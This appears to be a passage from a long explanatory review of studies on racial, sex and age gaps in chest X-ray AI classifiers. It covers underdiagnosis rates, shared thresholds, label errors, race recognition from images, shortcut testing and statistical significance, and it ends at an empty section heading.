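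The rate of missed disease was often higher in patients who belonged to two disadvantaged groups than in those who belonged to one. In MIMIC-CXR, the model missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women. The highest rates were in patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. The smallest combined groups did not always have the highest rates. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues omitted groups with 15 or fewer members.

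Groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the models selectively underdiagnose these groups, since random error would have raised both rates. Random error is a poor explanation, but the same pattern appears whenever two groups share a threshold and one has higher "no finding" scores, whatever the cause of the higher scores.

A third measure favoured different groups. Among patients the model called healthy, a smaller share of women than men were actually sick, and a smaller share of younger than older people. Differences in prevalence can produce this pattern. In a hypothetical example, 500 of 1,000 young patients and 900 of 1,000 old patients are sick. A model misses 20% of the sick young patients and 15% of the sick old ones, and recognises 80% of the healthy patients in both groups. It clears 500 young patients, of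 whom 100 (20%) are sick, and 215 old patients, of whom 135 (63%) are sick. The model misses sick young patients more often, but its "no finding" result is much more likely to be correct for a young patient. When prevalence differs, no imperfect model can make all three rates equal across groups.

### Prevalence and the shared threshold

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, accepted that the error rates differed and said they were not defending the models as fair, but argued that the experiment could not show why the rates differed. Groups in these datasets differ in age and race, in how common each disease is, and possibly in how accurately doctors diagnose them. Each of these differences can produce a gap in error rates, and the remedies differ.

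Their most concrete example was the difference in prevalence between subgroups. Among women over 40 in CheXpert, the "no finding" label applies to 7% of white women and 9% of Asian and Black women. Among women under 40, it applies to 15% of white women, 14% of Asian women and 21% of Black women.

A network that can roughly estimate a patient's age will learn from these shares. Suppose the lungs and heart on an X-ray look three times as likely in a healthy patient as in a sick one. Multiplying the odds by three, as in the edema example, gives a 23% probability of "no finding" for a Black woman over 40 and 44% for one under 40. If the threshold is between those figures, the model labels the younger woman "no finding" and flags the older one. It will therefore miss more of the younger women who are sick, even though it treats the image evidence the same way for both groups.

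Bernhardt and colleagues argued that developers can correct this kind of gap by resampling or reweighting the training data, or by adjusting thresholds, because a given appearance still indicates the same disease in every group.

In the 2021 article, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already answered part of this. They wrote that equal underdiagnosis rates remain desirable even when prevalence differs, since a model that misses a sick Black patient because disease is less common among Black patients still puts that patient at a disadvantage. They also objected to separate thresholds because small combined groups have too few patients to set one accurately, race is partly a social category that people report inconsistently, and a threshold that equalises missed disease can widen the gap in false alarms.

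These answers concern what a hospital should want from a model, and they apply whatever causes the gap. They do not resolve the objection about causes, because they do not show that the models learned a bias from doctors.

Later evidence on race fits the critics' explanation. For *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), including two of the 2021 researchers, trained new "no finding" models on MIMIC-CXR. At a fixed threshold, the standard model again missed disease more often in Black patients than in white patients, but it also correctly identified a larger share of healthy Black patients than of healthy white patients. Neither AUROC nor how well the scores matched the actual frequency of "no finding" differed significantly between the two groups. If the model had read Black patients' X-rays less well, their AUROC should have been lower.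 By contrast, AUROC was clearly worse in older patients.

### What missed labels do to the measured rate

The second objection from Bernhardt and colleagues is more damaging. If doctors underdiagnose a group, some of its sick patients have a "no finding" label. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each dataset at random into training and test images, so the same errors appear in both. A model that has learned the doctors' mistakes will match the test labels and look accurate.

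In an invented example, groups A and B each contain 1,000 sick patients, 800 with obvious disease and 200 with subtle disease. A model misses 10% of the obvious cases and 60% of the subtle ones, so it misses 80 + 120 = 200 patients in each group, a true underdiagnosis rate of 20%. Doctors labelled every sick patient in group A correctly, but in group B they overlooked 150 of the 200 subtle cases and recorded "no finding".

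| | Group A | Group B | Group B, model has learned the doctors' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sick patients with a disease label | 1,000 | 850 | 850 |
| Labelled patients the model misses | 200 | 110 | 125 |
| Measured underdiagnosis rate | 20% | 13% | 15% |
| True underdiagnosis rate | 20% | 20% | 26% |

The measured rate in group B falls to 13% because the calculation excludes the 150 overlooked patients, whose disease is mostly hard to detect. The model correctly reports disease in 60 of them, but these count as overdiagnoses. In the last column, the model has learned from group B's labels to treat subtle disease as healthy, and it misses 90% of it. It now performs worse on group B than on group A, but the test shows the opposite.

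In this example, when doctors miss more diagnoses in a group, the group's measured underdiagnosis falls and its measured overdiagnosis rises. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the opposite, high underdiagnosis and low overdiagnosis, in the groups they expected doctors to underdiagnose. If those patients' labels do omit more disease, and the omitted cases are the hard ones, the true gaps are probably larger than the measured ones. Label errors of this kind are therefore unlikely to have created the reported pattern.

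Labelling software could create an apparent underdiagnosis gap by marking healthy patients as sick. Suppose the model misses 200 of 1,000 sick patients in group A, an underdiagnosis rate of 20%. If the software also wrongly labels 100 healthy patients in the group as sick, and the model correctly calls 80 of them healthy, the measured rate rises to 280/1,100, or about 25%, even though the model has missed no more sick patients.

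Rafferty and Rajan had two radiologists audit labels from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and the radiologists accepted only about half of them. In one MIMIC-CXR example from their article, the software labelled a patient as having pneumonia even though the report said nothing on the X-ray suggested it. They also note that labels usually describe a whole examination, so a frontal image can carry the label of a disease that only the side view shows. If a model classifies that frontal image as normal, the result is counted as a missed diagnosis. The audit was too small to tell whether errors were more common in one group than another.

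Zhang and colleagues had a radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the software had labelled "no finding", about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnicity. The label was right for only 64.1% of the reports. Its accuracy did not differ significantly by sex, by ethnicity or between their combinations, so wrong "no finding" labels are unlikely to explain the gaps between Black and white patients or between women and men.

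Accuracy did differ by age, and was worst in patients over 80 and best in those aged 18 to 40. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these errors may partly explain the models' poor AUROC in the oldest patients, although other diseases also make an old person's report harder to classify. The errors could also affect the 2021 results. If many sick people over 80 are labelled "no finding", their measured underdiagnosis rate may be too low, which would exaggerate the gap between old and young.

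The radiologist saw only the text of the reports, so the check could not reveal disease that the original radiologist had missed on the image. It also left out reports that the software had labelled as abnormal, so it could not find false disease labels. To avoid relying on the reports, Zhang and colleagues compared the model's scores with deaths in hospital. If radiologists overlooked more disease in Black patients, Black patients with a given "no finding" score should die more often than white patients with the same score. They saw no such difference, though patients in the "other" ethnic category died more often than expected from their scores. Death in hospital is a crude stand-in for disease on an X-ray, and many overlooked findings would not be fatal, so the objection about doctors' own errors remains open.

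### Adjusting for other differences between patients

Mukherjee and colleagues raised a related objection. As Lotfinia and colleagues summarise it, researchers must account for confounding factors before attributing a difference to a group. Age is the obvious possible confounder because underdiagnosis rates differed widely between age groups. A racial group whose sick patients are younger could have a higher underdiagnosis rate even if race had no effect on the model.

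Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues recognised the problem when they dropped Medicare patients. Their analysis of combined groups also partly addresses it by comparing, for example, Hispanic women with white women, which holds sex constant. But the analysis combines only two characteristics at a time, so the women compared can still differ in age, illness and the hospital unit that X-rayed them.

The last of these probably matters. The patients the models missed were more likely than other sick patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have a pleural effusion. A group with many small lesions and few effusions would have a high underdiagnosis rate with any model that detects lesions poorly. The number of findings per patient could also raise the rate, because the classifiers tested in Ontario missed more disease when it was a patient's only abnormality. Young patients probably have solitary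 findings more often than old ones.

Researchers have since adjusted for some of these differences. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* compares results on the original CheXpert test images with those on a resampled set. Lotfinia and colleagues explain that the resampling accounted for racial imbalance, age and disease prevalence, and reduced some of the differences in error rates. The AUROCs for "no finding" changed little by race but diverged by sex.

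| Test images | White | Asian | Black | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Resampled | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Adjustment can therefore uncover a gap as well as remove one. Lotfinia and colleagues also cite Lotter, who reduced an underdiagnosis gap between racial groups by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view. That result suggests part of the gap came from how staff took the images.

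These studies support Mukherjee's objection but do not settle how much of the 2021 gaps confounding explains. No adjustment can account for differences in who gets an X-ray, because people who never had one are missing from all of these datasets. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that emergency departments are less likely to order imaging for Black patients than for white patients in similar condition.

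### A vision-language model compared with radiologists

Newer models can learn without disease labels. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mainly examines CheXzero, which learned from MIMIC-CXR images and the text of their reports. Like the models that Sourget and colleagues tested, CheXzero classifies an X-ray by matching it to text, such as "The patient has pneumonia". Such models avoid the labelling software's mistakes but still learn from what radiologists wrote.

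CheXzero showed much the same pattern as the 2021 models when predicting "no finding" in MIMIC-CXR. Underdiagnosis was higher in women, in Black patients and in patients aged 18 to 40, and was about 20 percentage points higher in women aged 18 to 40 than in women over 80. Overdiagnosis was again lower in the groups with more underdiagnosis. Yang and colleagues found significant differences in prevalence between the groups, so the objection about shared thresholds applies here too.

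Doctors labelled the images in three of Yang and colleagues' test sets, so labelling software can't explain the gaps there. In one of these sets, PadChest, they examined 48 findings that CheXzero could detect reasonably well. Underdiagnosis rates differed by more than 5 percentage points between women and men for 31 of the findings, and by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 for 45 of them. Some of the largest gaps must reflect very small groups, such as the 100-point age gap for tracheostomy tubes, which doctors insert through the neck to help a patient breathe.

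Yang and colleagues also tested whether radiologists show the same gaps, which the earlier work had not done. They used 666 CheXpert test images that three board-certified radiologists had read independently. CheXzero matched or beat the radiologists in overall accuracy on an enlarged central shadow (AUROC 0.917), pleural effusion (0.938) and lung opacity (0.919). But its sensitivity differed more between women and men, old and young, and Black and white patients than the radiologists' did on average. The difference between white men and Black women was especially large. Yang and colleagues also report larger gaps for the model on VinDr, a set of 5,323 X-rays from two Hanoi hospitals, though VinDr does not record race.

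The reported p-values, some below 10⁻²⁰⁰, overstate the certainty of the comparison by race. Black patients supplied about 5% of CheXpert's images. If the test set had the same mix, it contained about 36 images of Black patients, including 15 of Black women, and only some of these patients had any given disease. The p-values are presumably so small because they were calculated by treating 1,000 random resamples of the same images as if they were independent observations.

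The radiologists also had an advantage, because other radiologists' judgments helped define the correct answers. If radiologists in general tend to overlook a disease in Black women, the reference labels will contain the same errors that the radiologists being tested make, and those radiologists will appear unbiased. CT scans or later diagnoses would be a fairer reference.

On MIMIC-CXR test images, CheXzero had smaller gaps for "no finding" than a conventional network trained on labels, with almost the same AUROC (0.85 for CheXzero and 0.84 for the conventional network). On the other four datasets, the conventional network's gaps were generally smaller. Yang and colleagues also tried naming the patient's group in the sentence, as in "The female patient has pneumonia". This narrowed the gaps for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia.

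## Race recognition from X-rays, and whether diagnosis depends on it

The models in the 2021 underdiagnosis study never received the patient's race, but a network can often predict the recorded race from the image. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reported this result, which radiologists had generally assumed was close to impossible. The paper also says that disease models appear to use this ability, to the disadvantage of some groups. However, a network can contain enough information to recognise race without race affecting its diagnoses, and the study made no new measurements of differences in diagnosis between groups.

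### How well networks recognise race

Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict race from several kinds of image. The table gives the AUROCs, which for CT and mammography are based on all the images from an examination.

| Image type | Categories | New patients, same source | Patients from other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | Asian, Black, white | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT | Black, white | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
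| Neck X-ray | Black, white | 0.91–0.92 | – |
| Hand X-ray | Black, white | 0.87–0.91 | – |
| Mammogram | Black, white | 0.81 | – |

The chest X-ray result is the most secure because it rests on more than 200,000 patients in MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and a collection from Emory University in Atlanta, and it held whichever of the three datasets was used for training. The CT network was trained and tested on only 512 patients. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues had reached an AUROC of just 0.66 on 1,296 chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the study's training method explains the low score, but they could not check because they had no access to the images.

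They then looked for characteristics that might reveal race. If Black and white patients differed in body build, for example, a network could identify race from build. So they tried to predict race from each characteristic without the image.

| Information used | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels, CheXpert | 0.52–0.57 |
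| Disease labels, MIMIC-CXR | 0.54–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

All of these are far below the results from images. The image networks also stayed accurate when the patients were more alike, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99 within bands of body mass index and 0.91 to 0.95 among X-rays labelled "no finding". A network trained on MIMIC-CXR images with an equal distribution of diseases fits this pattern less well, as it reached only 0.75. A smaller training set may explain much of that drop, since the disease labels alone predict race poorly.

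The network could still recognise race in damaged images. Its AUROC stayed above 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the network did better than chance. Adding noise reduced the AUROC to 0.74–0.80, and blurring reduced it to 0.64–0.72. When Gichoya and colleagues filtered out the broad shapes and left only fine texture, the network still recognised race, although the radiologists on the team could not identify the pictures as X-rays. In most cases the network did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole, and removing the brightest pixels, to hide bone, made little difference.

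No single recorded characteristic therefore explains the result. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that a combination might explain part of it, and an unrecorded factor might too. They doubted that differences in how staff took the images were responsible, because networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital site still recognised race. They also presumed that imaging procedures in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert did not depend on race, which later work on X-ray views gives reason to question.

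### Why a disease model can reveal race without using it

One way to test whether a disease model encodes race is to freeze the trained network, replace its last layer and train the new one to predict race from the outputs of the earlier layers. Gichoya and colleagues could predict race this way. Glocker, Jones and colleagues, a group that includes all three critics of the 2021 study, examined the test itself in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* by applying it on CheXpert to networks that could not have learned about race.

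| What the frozen network had been trained on | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random filters) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A network trained only on everyday photographs supported race prediction as well as one trained to detect disease. The disease model's score of 0.78 is therefore not evidence that it learned race because race was useful for diagnosis.

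A network can encode race without using it for diagnosis. Suppose a network reduces each X-ray to two numbers and adds them to get a disease score. A patient with the numbers 3 and 1 and a patient with 1 and 3 both score 4. If the difference between the numbers happens to follow race, a new last layer can separate the two patients by subtracting one number from the other, even though race has no effect on the disease score.

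Glocker and colleagues next trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together. They reasoned that if race helped with diagnosis, adding race labels should change how well the network detected disease. The AUROCs for "no finding" and pleural effusion barely changed. Sex, disease and race also varied along largely separate directions in the network's internal features. The joint network recognised race much better than the frozen disease model did, by about 0.17 in AUROC, so the disease model had not already encoded all the race information that the labels could add.

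However, the AUROC can miss an effect on the scores, and the error rates suggest there was one. On MIMIC-CXR, the ordinary network's sensitivity for effusion was 0.84 in white patients and 0.79 in Black patients, compared with 0.86 and 0.74 for the joint network. The FPR in Black patients also fell, from 0.15 to 0.11. Effusion is labelled on 27% of white patients' images and 16% of Black patients' images, so these changes are as expected if the joint network had lowered Black patients' scores to match the lower prevalence. The change on CheXpert was much smaller, and two separately trained networks can differ by chance. Still, the result suggests that a network that can predict race accurately can use it in diagnosis, even when the effect doesn't show in the AUROC.

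### Correcting the test set for age and prevalence

Glocker and colleagues built their resampled test sets by drawing images at random, allowing repeats, so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence. They kept the model and its threshold the same, so the error rates show how much of the racial gap remains when the groups are more alike.

| Underdiagnosis rate | White | Asian | Black |
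|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| MIMIC-CXR, resampled | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| CheXpert, original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| CheXpert, resampled | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The gap between Black and white patients shrank from six points to one in MIMIC-CXR and from three to zero in CheXpert. For these models, differences in age and disease account for most of the gap.

Age matters because Black patients were younger on average, by 5 to 8 years in CheXpert and 2 to 5 years in MIMIC-CXR, and models miss more disease in younger patients. Disease prevalence matters because it changes the mix of diseases among sick patients. Of the MIMIC-CXR images without a "no finding" label, 38% of white patients' images and 27% of Black patients' images showed an effusion. If a model missed disease in 10% of images with an effusion and 30% of the others, regardless of race, it would miss disease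 in 22% of the images from sick white patients and 25% of those from sick Black patients.

Resampling reuses the same patients, which makes the results look more precise than they are. In CheXpert, the 95% confidence interval for how often the model recognised healthy Black patients narrowed from 0.80–0.88 to 0.80–0.82, even though no patients were added.

The gap for pleural effusion remained after resampling. Sensitivity was 0.72 in Black patients and 0.78 in white patients in CheXpert, and 0.80 and 0.85 in MIMIC-CXR. In MIMIC-CXR the AUROC was slightly higher for Black patients, so the model ranked their images well but scored them too low for the shared threshold. In CheXpert the AUROC was also lower for Black patients (0.85 against 0.87), which a different threshold would not fix. Glocker and colleagues point to label errors as one possible cause, and resampling cannot correct those.

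They also ran each model on the other hospital's images. The gaps stayed nearly the same, which they took as a sign that the gaps came from the test patients rather than the model's training. That inference is shaky because Black patients were younger and more often had a "no finding" label in both datasets, so both models could have learned the same association.

### A foundation model with larger gaps

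A second study, *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023), applied these methods to a foundation model that Sellergren and colleagues had trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, over 700,000 of them from India. Outside researchers can use its output but cannot retrain it. Glocker and colleagues trained three classifiers on that output and compared them with a conventional network, using 127,118 CheXpert X-rays from 42,884 patients.

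In one study, researchers found the directions along which the features each model extracted from X-rays varied most, then tested whether patient groups differed along the top three, which mostly reflect disease. Of 12 comparisons by sex and race, 10 showed a significant difference in the foundation model and 4 did in the conventional network.

Diagnostic performance here is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, measured on a resampled test set. For women, the foundation model's classifiers scored 6.8–7.8% below their own average on "no finding", and for Black patients they scored 10.7–11.6% below it on effusion. These percentages are relative, so a drop from 0.59 to 0.55 counts as 6.8%.

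The drop for women comes mainly from false alarms among healthy patients. In their preprint's detailed results, Glocker and colleagues report that the classifiers correctly recognised 73–76% of healthy women's images, compared with 81–83% of healthy men's. The classifiers missed disease at similar rates in both sexes, wrongly clearing 20–21% of women's images that showed disease and 19–20% of men's.

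The foundation model encoded sex and race more strongly and also had larger performance gaps, but this does not show that the stronger encoding caused the gaps. The models also differed in training data and design, and the foundation model's classifiers were less accurate overall. Everyday AI (2024) reports that later research at MIT found an association across more models, but this does not establish causation either. A better test would vary how strongly one kind of model encodes a characteristic while keeping everything else about the model the same.

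### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues developed such a test in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023). They mainly studied age, which is harder to judge than race because age really does affect the risk of many diseases. For effusion on the NIH images, the procedure was as follows:

1. Train a network with two outputs, one for effusion and one for age.
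2. Multiply the age output's influence on the shared layers by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the layers keep more information about age, and a negative factor makes them discard it.
3. Freeze the network and train a new last layer to predict age. Its average error, in years, shows how much information about age remains.
4. Measure how steeply sensitivity and the FPR change with the patient's age. If the average slope is *s*, performance changes by a factor of about *e*^(10*s*) per decade, so a slope of 0.02 means about 22%.
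5. Repeat for 25 factors and five random starting points, then check whether the networks that know more about age are also less fair.

An ordinary network for detecting effusion, with no age output, contained enough information to predict age with an average error of 11.9 years. Guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4 years.

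Brown and colleagues ran the test on the original training data and on two altered versions. In one version, they selectively dropped images to widen the age difference between patients with and without effusion, and in the other they removed that difference. A negative correlation in the table means that networks with larger age-prediction errors, which encoded less information about age, were fairer.

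| Training data | Age difference, effusion vs none | Correlation of age error with unfairness | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Widened | 11.2 years | −0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Balanced | About 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

When the difference was widened, the networks clearly used age as a shortcut. Making them discard information about age roughly halved the unfairness and reduced accuracy only slightly. With balanced data there was no sign of a shortcut, and the AUROC was 0.883, about the same as the 0.882 on the original data. The evidence for a shortcut in the original data is weak, and the test detects only whether a shortcut is present, not how much harm it does.

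Among networks that encoded age about equally well, with an age error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data and 47% after training on the widened data. How much information a network encodes about a characteristic is therefore a poor guide to whether its diagnoses depend on that characteristic. Unfairness can also have other causes. In a model for skin conditions, performance on acne varied greatly with age, but changing how much age information the model encoded had no clear effect.

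Using the same test, Brown and colleagues did find a shortcut for race in cardiomegaly networks trained on CheXpert, with race recorded as Black or white. Networks that encoded race more strongly had larger gaps in error rates (correlation 0.47, p < 0.001), and some networks were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate. This is the best evidence that race information can affect a diagnosis. Prevalence is a plausible reason, since cardiomegaly was labelled on 20% of Black patients' images and 12% of white patients' images in the CheXpert sample that Glocker and colleagues used. But Black patients in CheXpert are younger, so training a network to discard race may have made it discard some information about age. Repeating the test on patients matched for age would separate the effects of race and age.

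Sharma's *Shortcut or Overlap* (2026) used matching of this kind for age and sex. Sharma removed the directions that correspond to age and sex from a foundation model's embeddings, then retrained a disease classifier on the rest. For cardiomegaly and effusion on NIH images, the AUROC fell by 0.013 to 0.026. The classifier may have used age and sex to guess who was sick, or the signs of disease may resemble the signs of ageing, so that removing one removes part of the other. Sharma repeated the test on pairs of sick and healthy patients of the same sex and nearly the same age, among whom age and sex cannot help identify the sick patient. The loss fell below 0.005, the smallest the test could reliably detect, which supports the first explanation. Sharma did not test race.

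In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) removed the directions encoding sex, race and age from foundation models' embeddings of CheXpert images, and underdiagnosis gaps between age groups shrank. They removed all three together, so the result does not show which removal narrowed the gaps.

### X-ray views and image processing

Models may also recognise race from how staff take and process the images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites Lotter (2024) as evidence that the view is a major contributor to race recognition. If staff X-ray patients of one racial group in bed more often, an anteroposterior (AP) view becomes a clue to race.

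The view cannot fully explain how models recognise race. If 60% of one group's images and 40% of another's were AP views, guessing race from the view alone would give an AUROC of only 0.60. Reaching 0.97 would take a difference of 94 percentage points between the groups. Other clues must contribute, and some may lie in the brightness of the image. Burns and colleagues (2023) investigated whether race is embedded in the grey levels rather than in the anatomy. Sutariya and Petersen report that a count of the pixels at each grey level is enough to identify race, with no information about shape. Both image processing and body build change those counts, so the finding does not show where the clue comes from.

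*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also concluded that models tell racial groups apart by how the images were taken, not by anatomy. It based this on the output of a program that compares two sets of X-rays and describes the differences in words. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the program's first suggestion was right only 47% of the time on a benchmark with known answers, and a classifier may not use the visible differences between two groups.

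Changing the images before training gives a more direct test. Sutariya and Petersen trained networks to diagnose disease on MIMIC-CXR after cropping each image to the lungs, blacking out everything outside them, or evening out the contrast. They used only frontal views and one image per patient. The table below shows results on CheXpert, an external test set. The last column is the average difference in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups.

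| Images | AUROC for race | AUROC for disease | Racial difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Contrast evened out | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |
| Cropped to the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Outside the lungs blacked out | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which made race harder to predict while barely worsening diagnosis. Blacking out parts of the image reduced race information the most but did not change the racial difference, while evening out the contrast narrowed the difference without reducing race information. On new MIMIC-CXR images, cropping did not reduce race information at all. As in the age experiments, reducing the information a model had about a characteristic did not reliably make the model fairer.

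Lotter examined diagnosis directly and found that using a separate threshold for each view narrowed a racial underdiagnosis gap. Suppose that, at a shared threshold, a model misses disease in 10% of AP images and 25% of PA images, regardless of the patient's race, and that AP views make up 70% of the images of sick patients in one group and 40% in another. The model would then miss disease in 14.5% of the first group's images and 19% of the second's. Separate thresholds that gave both views the same miss rate could close that gap.

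| | First group missed | Second group missed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold | 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 25% = 14.5% | 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 25% = 19% |
| Thresholds that give 16% in each view | 16% | 16% |

The gap closes even though neither the model nor the person setting the thresholds was given any patient's race. This avoids some of the objections that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues raised to separate thresholds for racial groups, such as small samples and inconsistent categories. But closing the gap this way does not prove that the view itself caused it. Patients X-rayed in bed are usually sicker, and their disease may be easier to see, so the view may partly be a proxy for severity.

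### What "race" means in these records

In all of this work, race is a category in a patient's record. Gichoya and colleagues used self-reported race and defined race as a social, political and legal construct that combines how people see themselves with how others see them. It is not a measure of ancestry, and genetic variation is greater within racial groups than between them. Race was unknown for 28% of the CheXpert patients and 15% of the MIMIC-CXR patients in their study. They left out Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded this group differently, and Native American patients because there were too few.

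A network that predicts race from an X-ray uses something in the image that correlates with race. This could reflect body build, past illness, the X-ray machine, or the part of the hospital where the patient was treated. Researchers can edit an X-ray to enlarge the heart and measure how the network's scores change, but they cannot do the same for race because nobody has identified which features to change.

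None of these experiments changed race information alone and measured its effect on the "no finding" label, so they don't show that recognising race caused the underdiagnosis reported in 2021. The shortcut test for race covered one finding at one hospital and did not separate race from age. Nobody has explained why sensitivity for effusion remained lower in Black patients after resampling.

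## One decision threshold for every group: a 2026 test of 133 models

Glocker and colleagues found that a model could rank Black and white patients' X-rays about equally well and still make different errors at a shared threshold. Lotfinia and colleagues tested how general this pattern is. They trained and tested 133 classifiers on the output of 13 public pretrained networks, called encoders, using 702,206 images from ten datasets. Of these, 117 detect findings on chest X-rays, one for each combination of nine encoders and 13 findings. The other 16 detect skin cancer or glaucoma.

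Each classifier is a logistic regression trained on images pooled from several hospitals. It uses one threshold for all patients, chosen to detect 80% of the positive images in a validation set. Changing the threshold is enough for a group whose scores are merely shifted, but the model itself has to improve if it ranks a group's images poorly.

### Separating a real gap from chance

For each classifier, Lotfinia and colleagues calculated the AUROC, sensitivity and FPR in every group and subtracted the lowest value from the highest. This gap can't be negative, so random variation makes it positive even when a model performs equally well in every group. Suppose the true FPR is 20% in every group and each group has 100 images without the finding. Each measured FPR then has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and the expected gap is 4.5 points with two groups and 8.2 points with four.

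Repeated X-rays of the same patient add to the variation. If a model raises a false alarm on one image, it will probably do so on the patient's next one. Suppose 100 patients have ten images each and the model always gives the same answer for all ten. The standard error is still 4 points, but a calculation that treats the 1,000 images as independent gives 1.3 points. To avoid this mistake, Lotfinia and colleagues resampled whole patients:

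1. Draw patients at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the sample has as many patients as the original. Include all of each patient's images.
2. For each group, subtract the FPR in the full test set from the FPR in the sample, which leaves only random variation.
3. Subtract the lowest of these differences from the highest to get a gap produced by chance.
4. Repeat 1,000 times. The p-value is approximately the share of samples in which the chance gap is at least as large as the observed one.

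They did the same for AUROC and sensitivity, and corrected the p-values for the number of models tested.

To check the method, Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the recorded races among patients, so that any remaining gap was due to chance. Before correction, the patient-level test found a significant FPR gap 5.2% of the time, close to the expected 5%. A test that treated images as independent found one 52% of the time. Some published racial gaps may therefore be weaker evidence than they appear. But when they re-examined 21 differences in sensitivity or FPR from earlier chest X-ray studies, 16 were still significant after a rough adjustment for repeated images. One was the 12.2-point underdiagnosis gap between groups defined by race and sex in the 2021 study, where chance would produce a gap of about 3.6 points.

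### Race differences within one hospital

When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from all hospitals, the AUROC differed significantly by race in 40 of the 117 chest X-ray models. Only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record race. All the Hispanic test patients came from MIMIC-CXR and 77% of the Asian patients came from CheXpert, so the pooled comparison partly measured a difference between hospitals. Within each hospital, no model's AUROC differed significantly by race.

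| Race differences across 117 models | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant AUROC gap | 0 | 0 |
| Median AUROC gap (expected by chance) | 0.060 (0.046) | 0.034 (0.033) |
| Median critical value for the AUROC gap | 0.082 | 0.065 |
| Models with a significant FPR gap | 107 | 54 |
| Median FPR gap (expected by chance) | 11.8 points (3.8) | 5.9 points (2.9) |
| Models with a significant sensitivity gap | 0 | 0 |

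In MIMIC-CXR, the median model's false positive rate was 12 percentage points higher for the racial group with the highest rate than for the group with the lowest. In CheXpert, the gap was 6 points. Chance accounts for perhaps a third of the gap in MIMIC-CXR and half of the gap in CheXpert.

Groups with a low FPR often had low sensitivity too, so a low FPR alone did not show that a model worked better for a group. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the median FPR was 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for white patients, but the models also detected disease in fewer of the positive images from Hispanic patients (50%, against 70%). Both rates fall when a group's scores are lower overall. Across all ages in MIMIC-CXR, the same racial group had both the lowest FPR and the lowest sensitivity in 60 of 117 models, when about 29 would be expected if the two were unrelated. In CheXpert the figures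 were 48 and 39, which is much weaker evidence of a link.

### What the missing AUROC differences leave open

The critical value is roughly the smallest observed gap that would give p < 0.05 before correction for multiple tests. In MIMIC-CXR it was 0.082 for the median model, so the difference between an AUROC of 0.86 in one group and 0.80 in another would usually not have been significant.

Lotfinia and colleagues also measured how often their test detects a real difference. They again shuffled race among patients, then added random noise to the smallest group's scores so that they ranked its patients less accurately. The test detected the difference 64% of the time when the noise produced a median AUROC gap of 0.078, and 25% of the time when the median gap was 0.042. These figures come from the pooled patients and uncorrected p-values, so the test is probably weaker within a single hospital.

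An AUROC difference too small to detect could still matter to patients. If scores follow bell curves of equal width and sensitivity is 80% in both groups, AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.80 correspond to FPRs of about 25% and 36%. Worse ranking could therefore produce an FPR gap as large as the median in MIMIC-CXR. Shifted scores are still the better explanation overall, because worse ranking would not explain why the groups with fewer false positives also tended to have more missed disease. But the results don't show that the models rank all racial groups equally well. Lotfinia and colleagues also acknowledge this and recommend testing for equivalence in larger groups, with the acceptable difference fixed in advance.

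### Sex, age and insurance

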